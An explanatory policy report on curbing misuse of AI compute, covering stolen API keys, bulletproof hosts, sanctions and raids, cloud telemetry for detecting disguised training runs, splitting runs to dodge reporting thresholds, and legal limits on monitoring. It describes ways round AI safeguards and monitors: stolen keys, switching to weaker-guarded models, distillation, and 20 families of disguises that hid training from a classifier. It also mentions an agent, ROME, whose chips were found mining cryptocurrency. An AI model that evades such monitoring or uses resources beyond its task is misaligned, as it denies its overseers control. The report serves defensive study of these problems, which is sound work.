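The hacktivist in the table avoided identity checks by using stolen keys. He mixed his requests with those of the keys' owners and got into the systems of at least 14 organisations. Stolen access also sells for about half the normal price, so an attacker may find it both cheaper and safer than a legitimate account. To catch him, an AI company has to notice a sudden change in how a customer behaves.

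Trusted-access programmes have a similar weakness, since an outsider can try to get in through an approved organisation. The attacker GTG-50020 targeted about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. He stole working API keys from one company but, Anthropic says, never reached the model.

A refused customer can also switch to another model. Anthropic observed this when Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, gave up because Fable's safeguards were spoiling the results, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another US company's model. Zhipu's staff chose these models because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Opus 4.6 is an older Anthropic model, so part of the switch was to another product of the same company. Stronger safeguards on a company's newest model protect less if an older model with weaker safeguards can do the same job.

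AI companies can't control how people use open-weight models on rented chips. Renting two servers, enough to run one of the larger models, costs about $44 an hour. Nobody blocks dangerous questions or stores them for 30 days, and the companies renting out the chips often ask little about who their customers are.

In 2026, abusers stole keys and opened accounts by the thousand to reach Claude, which suggests that free, open models were less useful to them than the best hosted ones. This objection therefore doesn't seem decisive, because abusers who are refused must still either accept worse answers or work to get back in.

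That cost is likely to shrink, partly because of distillation. A model trained on Claude's answers can acquire some of Claude's abilities without its safeguards, and Anthropic says these can include abilities in biology and hacking that the copied conversations barely touched. If an AI company fails to stop the fraudulent accounts used to collect those answers, and the company that trained the new model publishes it, harmful customers can use that model instead.

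For simpler work, the difference has already disappeared. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests of the Amazon findings, and Moonshot has published several of its Kimi models for anyone to download. A criminal who only needs a model for simpler work can run one of these himself on rented chips.

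## Hosting companies that serve criminals

A criminal who runs a model on rented chips needs a hosting company that will keep serving him despite complaints. Ordinary hosts usually cut off such a customer eventually, but bulletproof hosts promise not to. Cohen and Fogel found a marketplace for stolen AI access that was renting its servers from a bulletproof host. Nobody can expect these companies to police themselves, because their customers pay them to ignore complaints.

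### What a bulletproof host sells

In October 2026 the FBI seized the website of Virtualine, a Russian-speaking hosting company that advertised on crime forums. The US Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026) quotes several of the advertisements. Virtualine allowed every illegal use except "child contents" and terrorism, and boasted that it had "ignored more abuse than your last three therapists". In March 2026 it offered to protect customers who were the subject of an official police request by moving their servers to another shell company and switching them back on.

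Prosecutors say Virtualine broke even its own rule about children. From January 2026 it received complaints about sexual images of minors on a criminal forum it hosted. They came from police in Germany, Canada and Australia, the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and a victim's lawyer. Virtualine kept the forum online and helped its owners build a new site for selling the material.

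Reputation (R in the inequality from the first section) gives most operators a reason to act against abuse, but a bulletproof host's reputation for ignoring complaints attracts customers. If it acted against abuse, the lost sales (S) would be nearly its whole revenue. Only the expected penalty, qF, could change its behavior, and if the owner lives in a country that won't prosecute him, q is close to zero and no fine is large enough. Governments and victims therefore pressure the companies that supply the host, much as the United States pressures foreign datacenters through their chip suppliers.

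Many bulletproof hosts don't own any servers. Trend Micro's *The Hacker Infrastructure and Underground Hosting* describes a large number of them as marketplaces that resell space from other hosting companies. *Under the Shadow of Sunshine*, an academic study, examined how criminal servers moved from a few bad networks, which others could easily block, to ordinary hosts, where they are scattered among honest customers.

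Some of those ordinary hosts don't know who is renting from them. Dmytro Rashevskyi ran First VPN, a service that ransomware groups used to hide where their attacks came from. According to a US Treasury statement quoted in The Hacker News' *U.S. Sanctions First VPN Service and Malware Cryptor Seller Over Ransomware Support* (2026), he rented servers under false names because companies that had heard the complaints about him might have refused to rent to him. Their caution made him go to some effort, but a false name was enough to get around it.

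The host also needs internet addresses and a network number. Regional registries assign both, and other networks use the number to route traffic to the host's machines. A host that loses its number can get a new one in two to five business days and move the same addresses to it, according to *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued with agencies from five countries.

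The host must buy its connection to the rest of the internet from a larger company, called its upstream network. This dependence is probably the host's weakest point, because few companies sell such connections and they must also consider their many other customers.

Payment is harder to cut off. Virtualine took bitcoin, so no bank could refuse the transfer, and it marketed its bitcoin addresses as free of money-laundering checks. But the bitcoin ledger is public, so investigators can trace payments. Computer Crime Research Center's *FBI Seizes Domain of Bulletproof Hosting Provider Virtualine* (2026) cites a finding by TRM Labs, a company that traces such payments, that Virtualine received close to a fifth of the illicit money going to the bulletproof hosts TRM Labs tracked in 2026. Much of that money came from a Russian drug market, sextortion gangs and ransomware groups.

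### McColo, November 2008

McColo was a hosting company in San Jose, California. Its customers included the controllers of several large botnets, networks of hijacked computers that send spam on command. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels bounce back* (2008) attributed more than 75 percent of the world's daily spam to these botnets.

Complaints to McColo had achieved nothing. In *Another one bytes the dust*, Spamhaus, which tracks spammers, says that it and others had been warning about the company for several years. Brian Krebs, then a reporter at the Washington Post, spent four months collecting evidence from security companies and showed it to McColo's two upstream networks, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric. In Claburn (2008), *Spam Volume Drops When ISPs Terminate McColo*, a Hurricane Electric manager says his company reviewed the evidence and ended all its connections to McColo "within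 the hour". Global Crossing also withdrew its service, and McColo went offline on 11 November.

Spam dropped immediately, but reports of the drop ranged from 5 to 90 percent. Much of the variation came from whether people counted spam before or after filtering. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) examines the email arriving at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. One simple filter, which rejected messages sent to addresses that did not exist, threw out 900,000 messages on some days before McColo was disconnected and about 50,000 a day afterwards. Simple filters were already catching the botnets' mail, so people who counted only the spam that got past those filters saw a smaller drop.

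Four days after losing its connections, McColo bought a new one from a reseller that used the network of Telia, a European carrier. The botnets started sending spam again, but Telia cancelled the connection a few hours later.

Their owners then rebuilt elsewhere. Google (2009), which was filtering email for tens of thousands of companies, found that spam initially fell 70 percent and then rose 156 percent by January, to about 77 percent of its old level (0.30 × 2.56). The dates of full recovery come from eleven (2009), a German email security company, and from Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009).

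| Time | Measured by | Spam as a share of the earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| The day after | SpamCop | 40% |
| Two weeks later | IronPort | Under 50% |
| Two weeks later | MessageLabs | About 67% |
| January 2009 | Google | About 77% |
| First week of February | eleven | 100% |
| Second half of March | Google | 100% |

The effect therefore lasted about 12 to 18 weeks. If spam had climbed back in a straight line from 30 percent of its normal level, the disconnection would have prevented four to six weeks' worth of normal spam. The real figure was probably somewhat lower, because the early measurements suggest that spam rose fastest in the first two weeks. That is still a very good result for an hour's work at Hurricane Electric and four months of reporting.

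Later disconnections achieved less. Spam volumes recovered in under a month after a host called 3FN went offline in 2009, and in two days after another, Real Host, according to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010). Google had already suspected that spammers were rebuilding their botnets to survive the loss of a host. Many of McColo's botnet controllers had moved there from Intercage, an American host that went offline shortly before. After McColo was disconnected, some moved on to Russia, where American companies and police had less influence.

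The upstream networks may have acted quickly because Krebs brought much better evidence than an ordinary complaint contains, or because he was about to publish it in a national newspaper. They could have acted earlier, but warnings from specialists had not been enough to make them do so.

### Sanctions and guidance in 2025

Sanctions are meant to cut a host off from banks and suppliers even when its owners are out of reach. In 2025 the United States and its allies used them against three Russian hosts, Zservers, Aeza and Media Land. Authorities also announced early that year that they had taken Zservers down, according to ITPro's *A major ransomware hosting provider just got hit US with sanctions*. Zservers had served ransomware groups such as LockBit from a town in Siberia.

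The July measures against Aeza froze any property that its four named managers had in the United States or in the hands of Americans. The freeze also covered any company in which sanctioned persons held at least 50 percent. In November the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land, three of its managers and three related companies. People and businesses in the three countries may no longer deal with those sanctioned, and banks that do so risk sanctions themselves (Salmon, 2025, *US, UK & Australia sanction Russian host over ransomware links*).

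Aeza's managers responded by renaming the business. According to The Dallas Express, they registered a British company, Hypercore, and used it to move their infrastructure. The renamed business had operated for up to four or five months when the November sanctions added Hypercore and Aeza's new director. The July sanctions had already named another British front company for Aeza, so Britain was registering new companies for these hosts while also sanctioning them. The 50 percent rule doesn't solve this, because suppliers can apply it only if they know who really owns the new company.

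The European Union had a similar experience with Stark Industries, a host run by two Moldovan brothers and often used by Russia-backed hackers. Stark reached the internet mainly through two companies, the brothers' own PQHosting and the Dutch firm MIRhosting. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Netherlands Seizes 800 Servers, Arrests 2 for Aiding Cyberattacks* (2026), the EU sanctioned the brothers and PQHosting in May 2025 but not MIRhosting. This left Stark with one of its two main connections, whereas McColo had gone dark because it lost both of its own.

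News of the sanctions leaked about 12 days early, and in that time the network passed to a new Dutch company, WorkTitans. Tech Times' *Dutch FIOD Seizes 800 Servers of Bulletproof Hoster Powering Russian Cyberattacks* (2026) cites an analysis by the security company GreyNoise, which saw the malicious traffic move to WorkTitans between August and November 2025 without significant interruption.

In the same week as the Media Land sanctions, CISA and its partners published their guidance to internet providers, which contains only recommendations. It advises providers to keep a shared list of addresses they are confident are malicious, and to filter traffic from them. Providers should also agree on a code of conduct, under which they might block a bad network's addresses for 90 days and repeat the block if its owner hasn't removed the abusers. The guidance recommends targeting addresses as well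 as network numbers, which makes sense because a host can replace a blocked number within a week.

The guidance also recommends know-your-customer checks before a provider leases out its equipment. A provider might ask for proof of identity, company details and a payment of one cent from a bank account. The provider should also make the applicant send it a code, because bulletproof hosts often use email addresses and telephone numbers that can receive messages but not send them. Sending the code would take an honest customer only a minute.

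Providers may not follow the advice. A provider that filters has to pay for the work and deal with honest customers whose sites it blocks by mistake, while most of the people it protects are other companies' customers. CISA suggests writing the code of conduct into the contracts under which networks connect to each other. A provider that ignored the code would then risk losing its connections, which is a much stronger reason to comply than a recommendation.

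### Raids in 2026

Police used more direct methods in 2026. In May, European and North American authorities dismantled First VPN, which had operated since 2014. The table compares the year's two largest raids on hosts with the sanctions on Stark and Aeza.

| Measure | Host | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| EU sanctions, May 2025 | Stark Industries | The network had already passed to WorkTitans |
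| US sanctions, July 2025 | Aeza | New name and a new British company |
| Two arrests and 800 servers seized, May 2026 | WorkTitans | Customers learned that their data was gone |
| Domain and dozens of servers seized, October 2026 | Virtualine | An open letter on a second website within hours |

The Dutch raid on WorkTitans took place 363 days after the sanctions on Stark. The two men arrested were Andrey Nesterenko, who runs MIRhosting, and Youssef Zinad, whom KrebsOnSecurity identified as a co-owner of WorkTitans. Investigators suspect them of making resources available to a sanctioned company. Nesterenko denies evading sanctions and says the hardware and customers had moved to WorkTitans before the sanctions appeared. No court has decided the matter. The sanctions had barely inconvenienced Stark, but once Dutch police were willing to enforce them, they gave investigators a legal basis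 for entering two datacenters. Investigators might not have had that basis against a company that only rented servers to harmful customers.

Virtualine's reply to the FBI suggests that losing a domain name does a hosting company little harm. In an open letter, the company disputed the allegations and said it could rebrand and build a new website in perhaps a day, according to Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026). Reports of the operation mentioned no arrests. Parts of the network were still reachable afterwards, but the security company Silent Push saw few other networks still carrying Virtualine's traffic, which is usually a sign of serious trouble.

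Silent Push also counted 50 bulletproof hosts that had lost their network numbers in the previous 12 months. But a host that loses its number once a year and takes a week to get a new one is offline only 2 percent of the time. To keep it offline half the time, somebody would have to take away its number every two weeks. Registries and upstream networks would need a standing arrangement to do that.

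Seizing servers does more lasting damage, because they hold the customers' data. Dutch police took dozens of Virtualine's machines from a datacenter in Limburg and obtained information on more than 3,000 customers, as Cybernews' *Bulletproof hosting provider taken offline in crackdown* reports. The police keep those records even if the host changes its name, which it can do in a day. Criminals pay these companies for protection from the police, so some may hesitate to pay the next one, though it is too early to tell how many.

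The Dutch could do this because the machines stood in the Netherlands. Media Land has an affiliate called Data Center Kirishi, and a host with its own building in Russia faces little risk of a raid. Western governments can still target such a company's upstream connections, foreign customers and money. Disconnection was the fastest of these methods in 2008 and needed no police, but it depends on all the upstream networks being willing to act together.

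### Ordinary hosts that are slow

The Dutch police distinguish bulletproof hosting from "bad hosting", in which a company unintentionally helps criminals. They believe the vast majority of Dutch hosts take measures against abuse. *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers* describes a range of responses to abuse, from companies that often remove malicious material within hours, through slower and more selective ones, to bulletproof hosts that never react.

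The faster a host removes phishing sites, the less the public is exposed to them, but a yearly count of incidents doesn't measure this. Suppose that criminals put 100 new phishing sites a week (an invented number) on each of two hosts. The first removes each site after six hours, so it has about four online at any moment, while the second takes ten days and has about 143. Both would have 5,200 incidents in a year, although the second exposes the public to 40 times as much phishing.

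Counts also mislead because they depend largely on the kind of business a host runs. *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?* found that a few features, such as how many domain names and addresses a host serves and how much shared hosting it sells, explain 84 percent of the differences in phishing counts. It concluded that the bad hosts add surprisingly little to the total, and suggested measuring diligence more directly by sending hosts abuse notices and timing the removals.

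*Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) proposed limits on abuse rates and continuous monitoring of hosts by independent researchers working with regulators. It noted that several of the most abused large companies sell cheap servers or domain names, which attract honest and criminal customers alike. A limit on the rate of abuse could therefore punish a company for its low prices. A deadline for answering well-documented notices would be fairer, because every host can control how quickly it responds, whatever its prices. The cheapest hosts would need more staff to meet it, and some would pass the cost on to customers who have done nothing wrong.

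A notice is worth answering quickly only if it contains good evidence. Sam Masiello of the security company MX Logic told Claburn that hosts that care about their reputation respond to complaints and evidence, and that anyone who gets no response should go to the next company up the chain. He said that getting a whole hosting company cut off takes a lot of evidence, since it may have legitimate customers. If a host acted on every unsupported complaint, competitors and censors could easily take websites offline.

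A dated notice can also establish what the host knew. MIRhosting said that before the press reports it had received no complaints or official requests about misuse of its network. If victims and researchers had sent their notices through a channel that recorded them, anyone could check such a claim. The case against Virtualine relies heavily on this kind of record. Notices came from several countries, and after they began to arrive, Virtualine built a new website for the same customer.

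## What an operator can learn by monitoring its machines

A hosting company that waits for complaints learns about abuse from the victims. It could also look for abuse in the records that cloud companies already keep for billing and maintenance. These records are fairly good evidence of how much computing a customer does and whether the customer is training a model, but poor evidence of whether the customer is harming anyone.

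### Signals that a cloud company already has

When a customer places an order, the cloud company records the number and type of chips and the required speed of the connections between them. A customer who rents ten thousand AI chips on a very fast network probably plans to train a large model, since few other jobs need such a network. The company then records the hours of use to bill the customer.

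While the job runs, the company can measure how much electricity each server draws and how much data passes between servers. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange results, in patterns that depend on how the customer divides the work. The company also meters traffic to and from the internet. A large training run needs little of this traffic, whereas a model that serves the public receives questions and sends answers all day.

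Heim and colleagues also estimated how easily a customer could change each signal to mislead the company.

| Signal | What the operator can infer | Can the customer change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | The largest job the customer could run | Hardly at all |
| Hours of use | An upper limit on the total computing | Hardly at all |
| Power draw | How hard the chips are working | Yes, but with a substantial loss of efficiency |
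| Traffic between servers | Whether the servers share one job, and of what kind | Yes, but perhaps with a substantial loss of efficiency |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Steady use suggests training, variable use suggests inference | Yes, but perhaps with a substantial loss of efficiency |
| Calculations counted by number format | Whether the job is AI or, say, a scientific simulation | Yes, with a moderate loss of efficiency |

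The signals in the last two rows come from inside the chips and are hard to collect from the bare-metal machines that most GPU rental companies offer. These companies still have the other signals because they own the building's power supply or network, or at least bill the customer.

### Estimating the size and type of a job

An operator can estimate the size of a job with one multiplication:

operations = chips × top speed of one chip × seconds × utilisation

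An operation is a single addition or multiplication. Utilisation is the share of the top speed that the job achieves, which is well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Training usually stores each number in two bytes, and at that precision an H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second, half its speed for one-byte numbers. For 1,000 H100s that run for 30 days at 40 percent utilisation, the result is

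1,000 × 990 trillion × 2.6 million × 0.4 ≈ 10²⁴

or a 1 followed by 24 zeros. An operator that can't measure utilisation can assume 100 percent, which gives a ceiling of 2.6 × 10²⁴. The ceiling holds whether the customer ran one job or a hundred. An operator with access to the chips' own counters can replace it with a much closer estimate.

The type of job is harder to establish. Heim and colleagues suggest that a cloud company first run known jobs on its own hardware and record their signals. It can then set limits by hand or train a classifier, a program that sorts new jobs by how closely they resemble the known ones. It would also ask large customers to declare what jobs they are running, compare the declarations with the signals, and follow up the unclear cases. The declarations are useful even if the classifier is mediocre, because the company can ask a customer to explain a clear mismatch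 between the declaration and the signals.

Earlier researchers had used data from more than 3,000 AI jobs to tell such jobs apart with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that this accuracy would carry over to a commercial datacenter. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware, and the customers in those tests had not tried to hide anything. An error rate of 5 percent may also be too high if each false alarm leads to a report to a regulator.

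### A test with disguised jobs

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether an operator can recognise training when the customer disguises it. Once a second, they took nine readings from Nvidia's standard software, including power draw, temperature, memory in use and how busy the chip is. Taking the readings does not noticeably slow the job, and none of them contains the customer's code or data.

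Researchers made 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop card to the B200, a datacenter chip newer than the H100. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 that were disguised, and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. The classifier calculated 166 statistics from every 30 seconds of readings, and 400 decision trees then voted on whether the chip was training a model.

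The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time across the whole collection. It recognised 98.9 percent of the training samples and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of the rest. It also worked on unfamiliar hardware, with accuracy above 99 percent when Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight chip models and tested it on the ninth.

If training is rare, a false alarm rate of 3.1 percent can make most alarms false. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 samples at a datacenter come from training. The classifier would flag about 10 samples correctly and about 31 by mistake, so three-quarters of the alarms would be false. The operator could wait for repeated alarms before acting, but that helps less if the same job keeps triggering false alarms.

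Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds in which they invented new disguises and retrained the classifier against them. By the end, they had 20 families of disguise. The table gives the share of disguised training that the classifier detected. The ranges cover the different disguises in a round.

| Round | Classifier had seen no disguises | Had seen other disguises | Had seen this disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
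| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0–91% | 80–100% | 100% |
| 3 | 52–60% | 87–100% | 100% |
| 4, one chip | 19–100% | 98–100% | 100% |
| 4, several chips | 72–100% | Over 99% | 100% |
| 5, customer knows how the classifier works | Not tested | 43–87% | 100% |

A classifier trained only on honest customers is nearly useless against some disguises. One trained on a variety of disguises does much better against a new one, averaging 95.2 percent, or 92.2 percent including the fifth round. An operator should judge the method by the third column, since it won't have real customers' disguises to train on in advance.

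In the fifth round, some disguises hid up to 94 percent of the training from the previous version of the classifier, which gives an operator a reason to keep its working classifier secret. Rahman and Tajdari have released theirs so that others can look for weaknesses. This is good for research, but if an operator used the released classifier unchanged, its customers could study it too.

Training is hard to hide because it takes more computation than answering questions. A model processes text once to answer a question, but training on the same text also requires calculating how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the processing itself. A customer can rearrange this work but can't avoid it. Disguising the work also uses energy elsewhere in the machine. On a desktop computer that Rahman and Tajdari connected to a power meter, several disguised jobs drew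 180 to 230 watts outside the AI chip, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific jobs. An operator that measures power at the socket as well as in the chip could therefore catch some customers it would miss using the chip's readings alone.

The experiments were small. The runs averaged less than three minutes each, about 65 hours in total, and none used more than eight chips, whereas a leading model trains for months on tens of thousands. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger runs to be easier to recognise because the chips have to communicate more. This is plausible, and their multi-chip results support it, but nobody has tested it at the scale of a leading model. The experiments also left out inference that serves many users at once, which companies that sell model answers do every day, so the false alarm rate for such customers is unknown.

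The method also depends on genuine readings. A customer who controls the software on a bare machine might report false ones, so Rahman and Tajdari call for chips that protect and sign their own readings. Until such chips are common, the method suits operators that keep control of the software on their machines.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier may be more useful against stolen compute than against paid harmful use. A company that runs its own machines knows what they should be doing, so any other kind of job is suspicious. The classifier first decides whether a job is AI at all, which is what the team training the agent ROME needed to know when some of its chips were mining cryptocurrency. Rahman and Tajdari had this case in mind, since they included 36 mining runs in their collection, but they didn't publish a separate accuracy figure for mining.

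### Training runs split among several companies

A customer can try to avoid a reporting rule by dividing a large training run among several accounts or cloud companies so that each part stays below the threshold, just as some bank customers split up large cash deposits. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to detect this.

Each cloud company would compare every job with limits on total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between servers. A job that exceeds all three limits would count as training, and one that exceeds only some would count as possible training. For total operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴ when the law requires reports at 10²⁶, so that the company still notices the parts of a divided training run. The job with 1,000 H100s would just reach the 10²⁴ limit.

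The companies would report such jobs to a regulator or to one another, using a code number instead of the customer's name. Someone would then add up each customer's jobs, including jobs that follow one another and jobs that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the total exceeded 10²⁶, or the customer was computing fast enough to reach that soon, an inspector would examine the jobs more closely.

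The limit on speed addresses customers who are willing to train a model slowly. Seferis and Fist want to delay evasion rather than make it impossible, so that it takes three years or more and the resulting model is well behind the best ones. At 40 percent utilisation, a customer would need about 2,700 H100s to reach 10²⁶ operations in three years, so anyone with noticeably more than that would come under scrutiny.

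Heim and colleagues mainly argue that a customer can add misleading activity to a job but can't remove the computing that training needs. This is convincing for the total amount of computing, which the operator knows from its billing records. They add that each new generation of models has needed roughly ten times the computing of the last. If the threshold is slightly above what today's largest models needed, a customer would have to split the next model's training among more than ten companies, and few companies have enough chips to take a share.

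Seferis and Fist did not test any of this on real data, and some of their assumptions are optimistic. They assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can train a leading model. More than 100 companies rent out AI chips, and although most are much too small for a whole training run, a part of a run that uses 10²⁴ operations needs only 1,000 chips for a month. The companies would also have to share information about their customers, which they have little commercial reason to do. They would need identity checks to recognise the same customer under different names.

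Seferis and Fist concede that the method would fail if the parts of a run could train almost independently, because so little data would pass between them that nothing would connect them. In experiments they cite, researchers cut the communication about 500-fold, but only on small models of up to 1 billion parameters and with no more than 32 chips. They say even a thousandfold cut would leave noticeable traffic in a leading model's training run, because such a run should exchange almost nothing with the outside world.

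The method would also flag honest customers, such as a weather service running a very large simulation. Seferis and Fist accept this because so few customers buy computing on that scale that an inspector could visit them all.

### Small jobs that no threshold registers

The 10²⁶ threshold comes from a US executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above it. The government withdrew the order in January 2025. Heim and colleagues calculated that a run of this size would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days. With the chip speed used here and their assumption of 34 percent utilisation, about 38,000 would be enough. Very few customers can rent even 38,000.

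The table compares some smaller jobs with the threshold, assuming 40 percent utilisation.

| Job | Operations | Share of 10²⁶ | Time the same chips need to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s for a day | 3 × 10²⁰ | 0.0003% | 1,000 years |
| 160 H100s for 30 days | 1.6 × 10²³ | 0.16% | 50 years |
| 1,000 H100s for 30 days | 10²⁴ | 1% | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s for 30 days | 10²⁶ | 100% | 30 days |

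Eight H100s for a day cost about $530 at the October 2026 rental price. A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 70 billion parameters could produce about 2 billion tokens with 3 × 10²⁰ operations. Inference usually keeps chips less busy than training does, but even a tenth of that output, 200 million tokens, is enough for 400,000 phishing emails of 500 tokens each.

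Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. A government would have to divide it by more than 300,000 to cover this job, and operators would then have to report everyone who rented a single server for a day. The order also applied only to training, so a customer could have used any amount of computing for inference without reporting it. The threshold suited its purpose, which was to learn about new models that might be dangerous, but it was not designed to find people who misuse existing ones.

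Workload classification doesn't fill this gap, because harmful and harmless inference are physically almost the same. A model turns each question into numbers and multiplies them by its parameters. Two questions of equal length, with answers of equal length, require nearly the same number of multiplications and nearly the same power, whether the user wants to repair a security hole or exploit it. The espionage group that misused Claude Code claimed to be testing its clients' defences, and this deceived the model even though it could read the full requests. A company that sees only power draw and chip use has far less information about what a user intends.

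Outside signals can at best reveal what sort of model is running. Rahman and Tajdari cite a system called WAVE that told types of inference apart with 87 to 93 percent accuracy, but its measurements made the jobs take at least 13 times as long. Even a perfectly accurate version that didn't slow the jobs would be little help, since a criminal and a hospital can run the same open-weight model.

An operator that relies on simple averages can also mistake inference for training. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 configurations of non-training jobs, and 35 percent fell within the normal range for training on a common measure, the number of calculations per byte of memory traffic. Their classifier avoids most such mistakes by tracking the signals over time.

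Internet traffic is the most useful signal for detecting some kinds of harm. An operator can see that a rented server is contacting thousands of unfamiliar addresses or sending huge amounts of email, without reading the messages. That could reveal a hacking or spam operation run from the server, but not someone who uses a model to design a toxin or write propaganda and then downloads the result.

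Usage records also help after harm has occurred. If a victim reports an attack at a certain hour, the operator can check which customer's servers were active then and where their traffic went. The records can confirm or weaken the complaint even though they would not have prompted an investigation by themselves.

### Data that operators have made themselves unable to read

To learn more, a cloud company would have to look at the customer's data, and the largest companies have designed their systems to prevent this. AWS states in its documentation that no person or system can log in to the underlying hosts in its Nitro design or read the memory of a customer's server. Even its most senior engineers can maintain the machines only through a limited set of recorded commands, none of which gives access to customer data.

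AWS says the protection is always on and doesn't require customers to change their software. AWSInsider (2024) quotes the company as saying that it also covers servers with AI chips, including the P4 and P5 types. AWS (2026) has written the restriction into its service terms, and it commissioned the security company NCC Group to review its claims. Some security specialists still doubt that current hardware would withstand a skilled team with unlimited physical access, but their doubts concern theft, and AWS has still ruled out doing routine monitoring itself.

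Confidential computing also removes some of the outside signals. NVIDIA explains that an H100 disables all its performance counters when a customer switches on confidential computing, because an attacker could use them to work out what the chip is doing. An operator would want the counters for much the same purpose. Without them, it can still count chips and hours and measure electricity and network traffic. Rahman and Tajdari report no tests with confidential computing on, so it is uncertain whether the nine readings they used would remain available and equally informative.

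Customers have little reason not to use confidential computing. NVIDIA reports that the protection barely slows inference on its newer Blackwell chips, although the company sells the chips and ran the tests itself. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to hide their data, as do AI companies that worry about theft of their models, so an operator can't treat the use of confidential computing as suspicious.

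The same technology might eventually help with monitoring. Heim and colleagues describe how a customer could use it to prove one fact about a job, such as that it left out a certain dataset or passed a certain safety test, without revealing anything else. When they wrote, nobody had fully tested this in commercial use. The method suits facts that the customer can state in advance. A customer running a general-purpose model can prove which model it is, but would find it much harder to prove that nobody will ever ask it a harmful question.

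### The constitutional objection in the United States

A government could order cloud companies to build a way into their customers' data. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025, Harvard Journal of Law & Technology) argues that such an order may violate the US Constitution. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It does not apply to a private company that searches its own systems for its own reasons, but courts may treat a company as an agent of the government if it searches mainly to help the police.

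Cases about images of child sexual abuse show when a company's search might count as the government's. US law requires online companies to report such images when they find them but does not require them to look. In 2020 a federal appeals court therefore held that Google was not acting for the government when it scanned users' files. Lu thinks cloud companies would not have been acting for the government under the Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule either, because it called for them to report training runs they knew about, but not to search for them. A law that required companies to inspect training data would be much harder to defend, since no large cloud company is publicly known to do this for its own purposes.

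The Fourth Amendment protects customers only if they also have a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu compares encryption to a locked container, which the police normally need a warrant to open. The law professor Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption does not create an expectation of privacy. He compared decrypting a message to translating a foreign language or solving a code, and said the Fourth Amendment had never protected people from investigators who worked out what they had written.

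Other lawyers reply that encryption shuts people out as a lock does, because nobody can guess a modern encryption key, whereas anyone can learn a language. They add that courts decided some of Kerr's examples on other grounds, such as the owner having abandoned the item. Lu also points out that the Supreme Court has since given more weight to technology. In 2014 it required a warrant to search an arrested person's phone, and in 2018 it protected records of where a phone had been, even though the phone company held them. No court has settled the question for encrypted cloud data, but these decisions make Kerr's position look weaker than it did in 2001.

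Usage records have much less protection. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that people have no right to privacy in the telephone numbers they dial, because they share those numbers with the phone company. By analogy, Lu expects that the Fourth Amendment would not stop the government from obtaining records of chips rented, hours used and payments made. The contents of encrypted files would remain protected.

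A cloud company might try to avoid the problem by having customers agree to searches in its terms of service, but courts disagree about whether that counts as consent. One court found that a Microsoft customer had given up his privacy by accepting terms that allowed the company to look at his files. Another held that customers kept their right to privacy in their email even though their internet provider had a right to access it. Lu found no clear notice in the terms of Amazon, Microsoft or Google that customers should expect their content to be monitored for the police.

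Cloud companies could challenge some orders under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. An order to report plain facts, such as the size of a training run, would probably survive. Lu thinks an order to judge whether a model could serve malicious purposes is more doubtful, because the answer is partly opinion. She thinks an order to write software that breaks the company's own encryption would likely be unconstitutional, because courts have treated some code as speech. Others reply that code that only performs a function doesn't express anything. The FBI and Apple argued about this in 2016 over a locked iPhone, but the FBI found another way into the phone before the courts could decide.

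Lu recommends limiting compulsory reports to usage figures and transaction records, and admits that giving a regulator less information makes the scheme less useful. The regulator can still learn most of what it needs about very large training runs from chip counts and hours, but it can learn almost nothing useful about harmful inference, because the evidence is in the content.

A cloud company that forwarded every alarm from a classifier to investigators could spoil the evidence it meant to provide. Two federal appeals courts have held that investigators needed a warrant to open material that no employee of the company had looked at, even though the company's software had flagged something in it. Two others have allowed similar searches without one. Having an employee review each case first, under the company's own rules against abuse, would be safer but would make monitoring more expensive.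 A government order to inspect customers' data might backfire, because a search that a company could lawfully make for its own reasons may require a warrant once the government demands it.

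## Laws that make cloud companies identify their customers

A government can find out who rents a server without anyone reading what is on it. India has required cloud companies to keep validated records of their customers since 2022. The United States drafted a similar rule for foreign customers in 2024 but never adopted it.

### From an order in 2021 to a draft in 2024

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The order did not cover American customers because it relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency.

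The department asked for public comments on the rules in September 2021 and received 21 comments. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, many commenters supported broad record-keeping, though most warned that the rules would be expensive. Many hoped that companies could be exempted if they followed a set of best practices, while others wanted no exemptions. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added duties concerning foreign resellers and large training runs. The department published its draft rules on 29 January 2024, three years after the first order.

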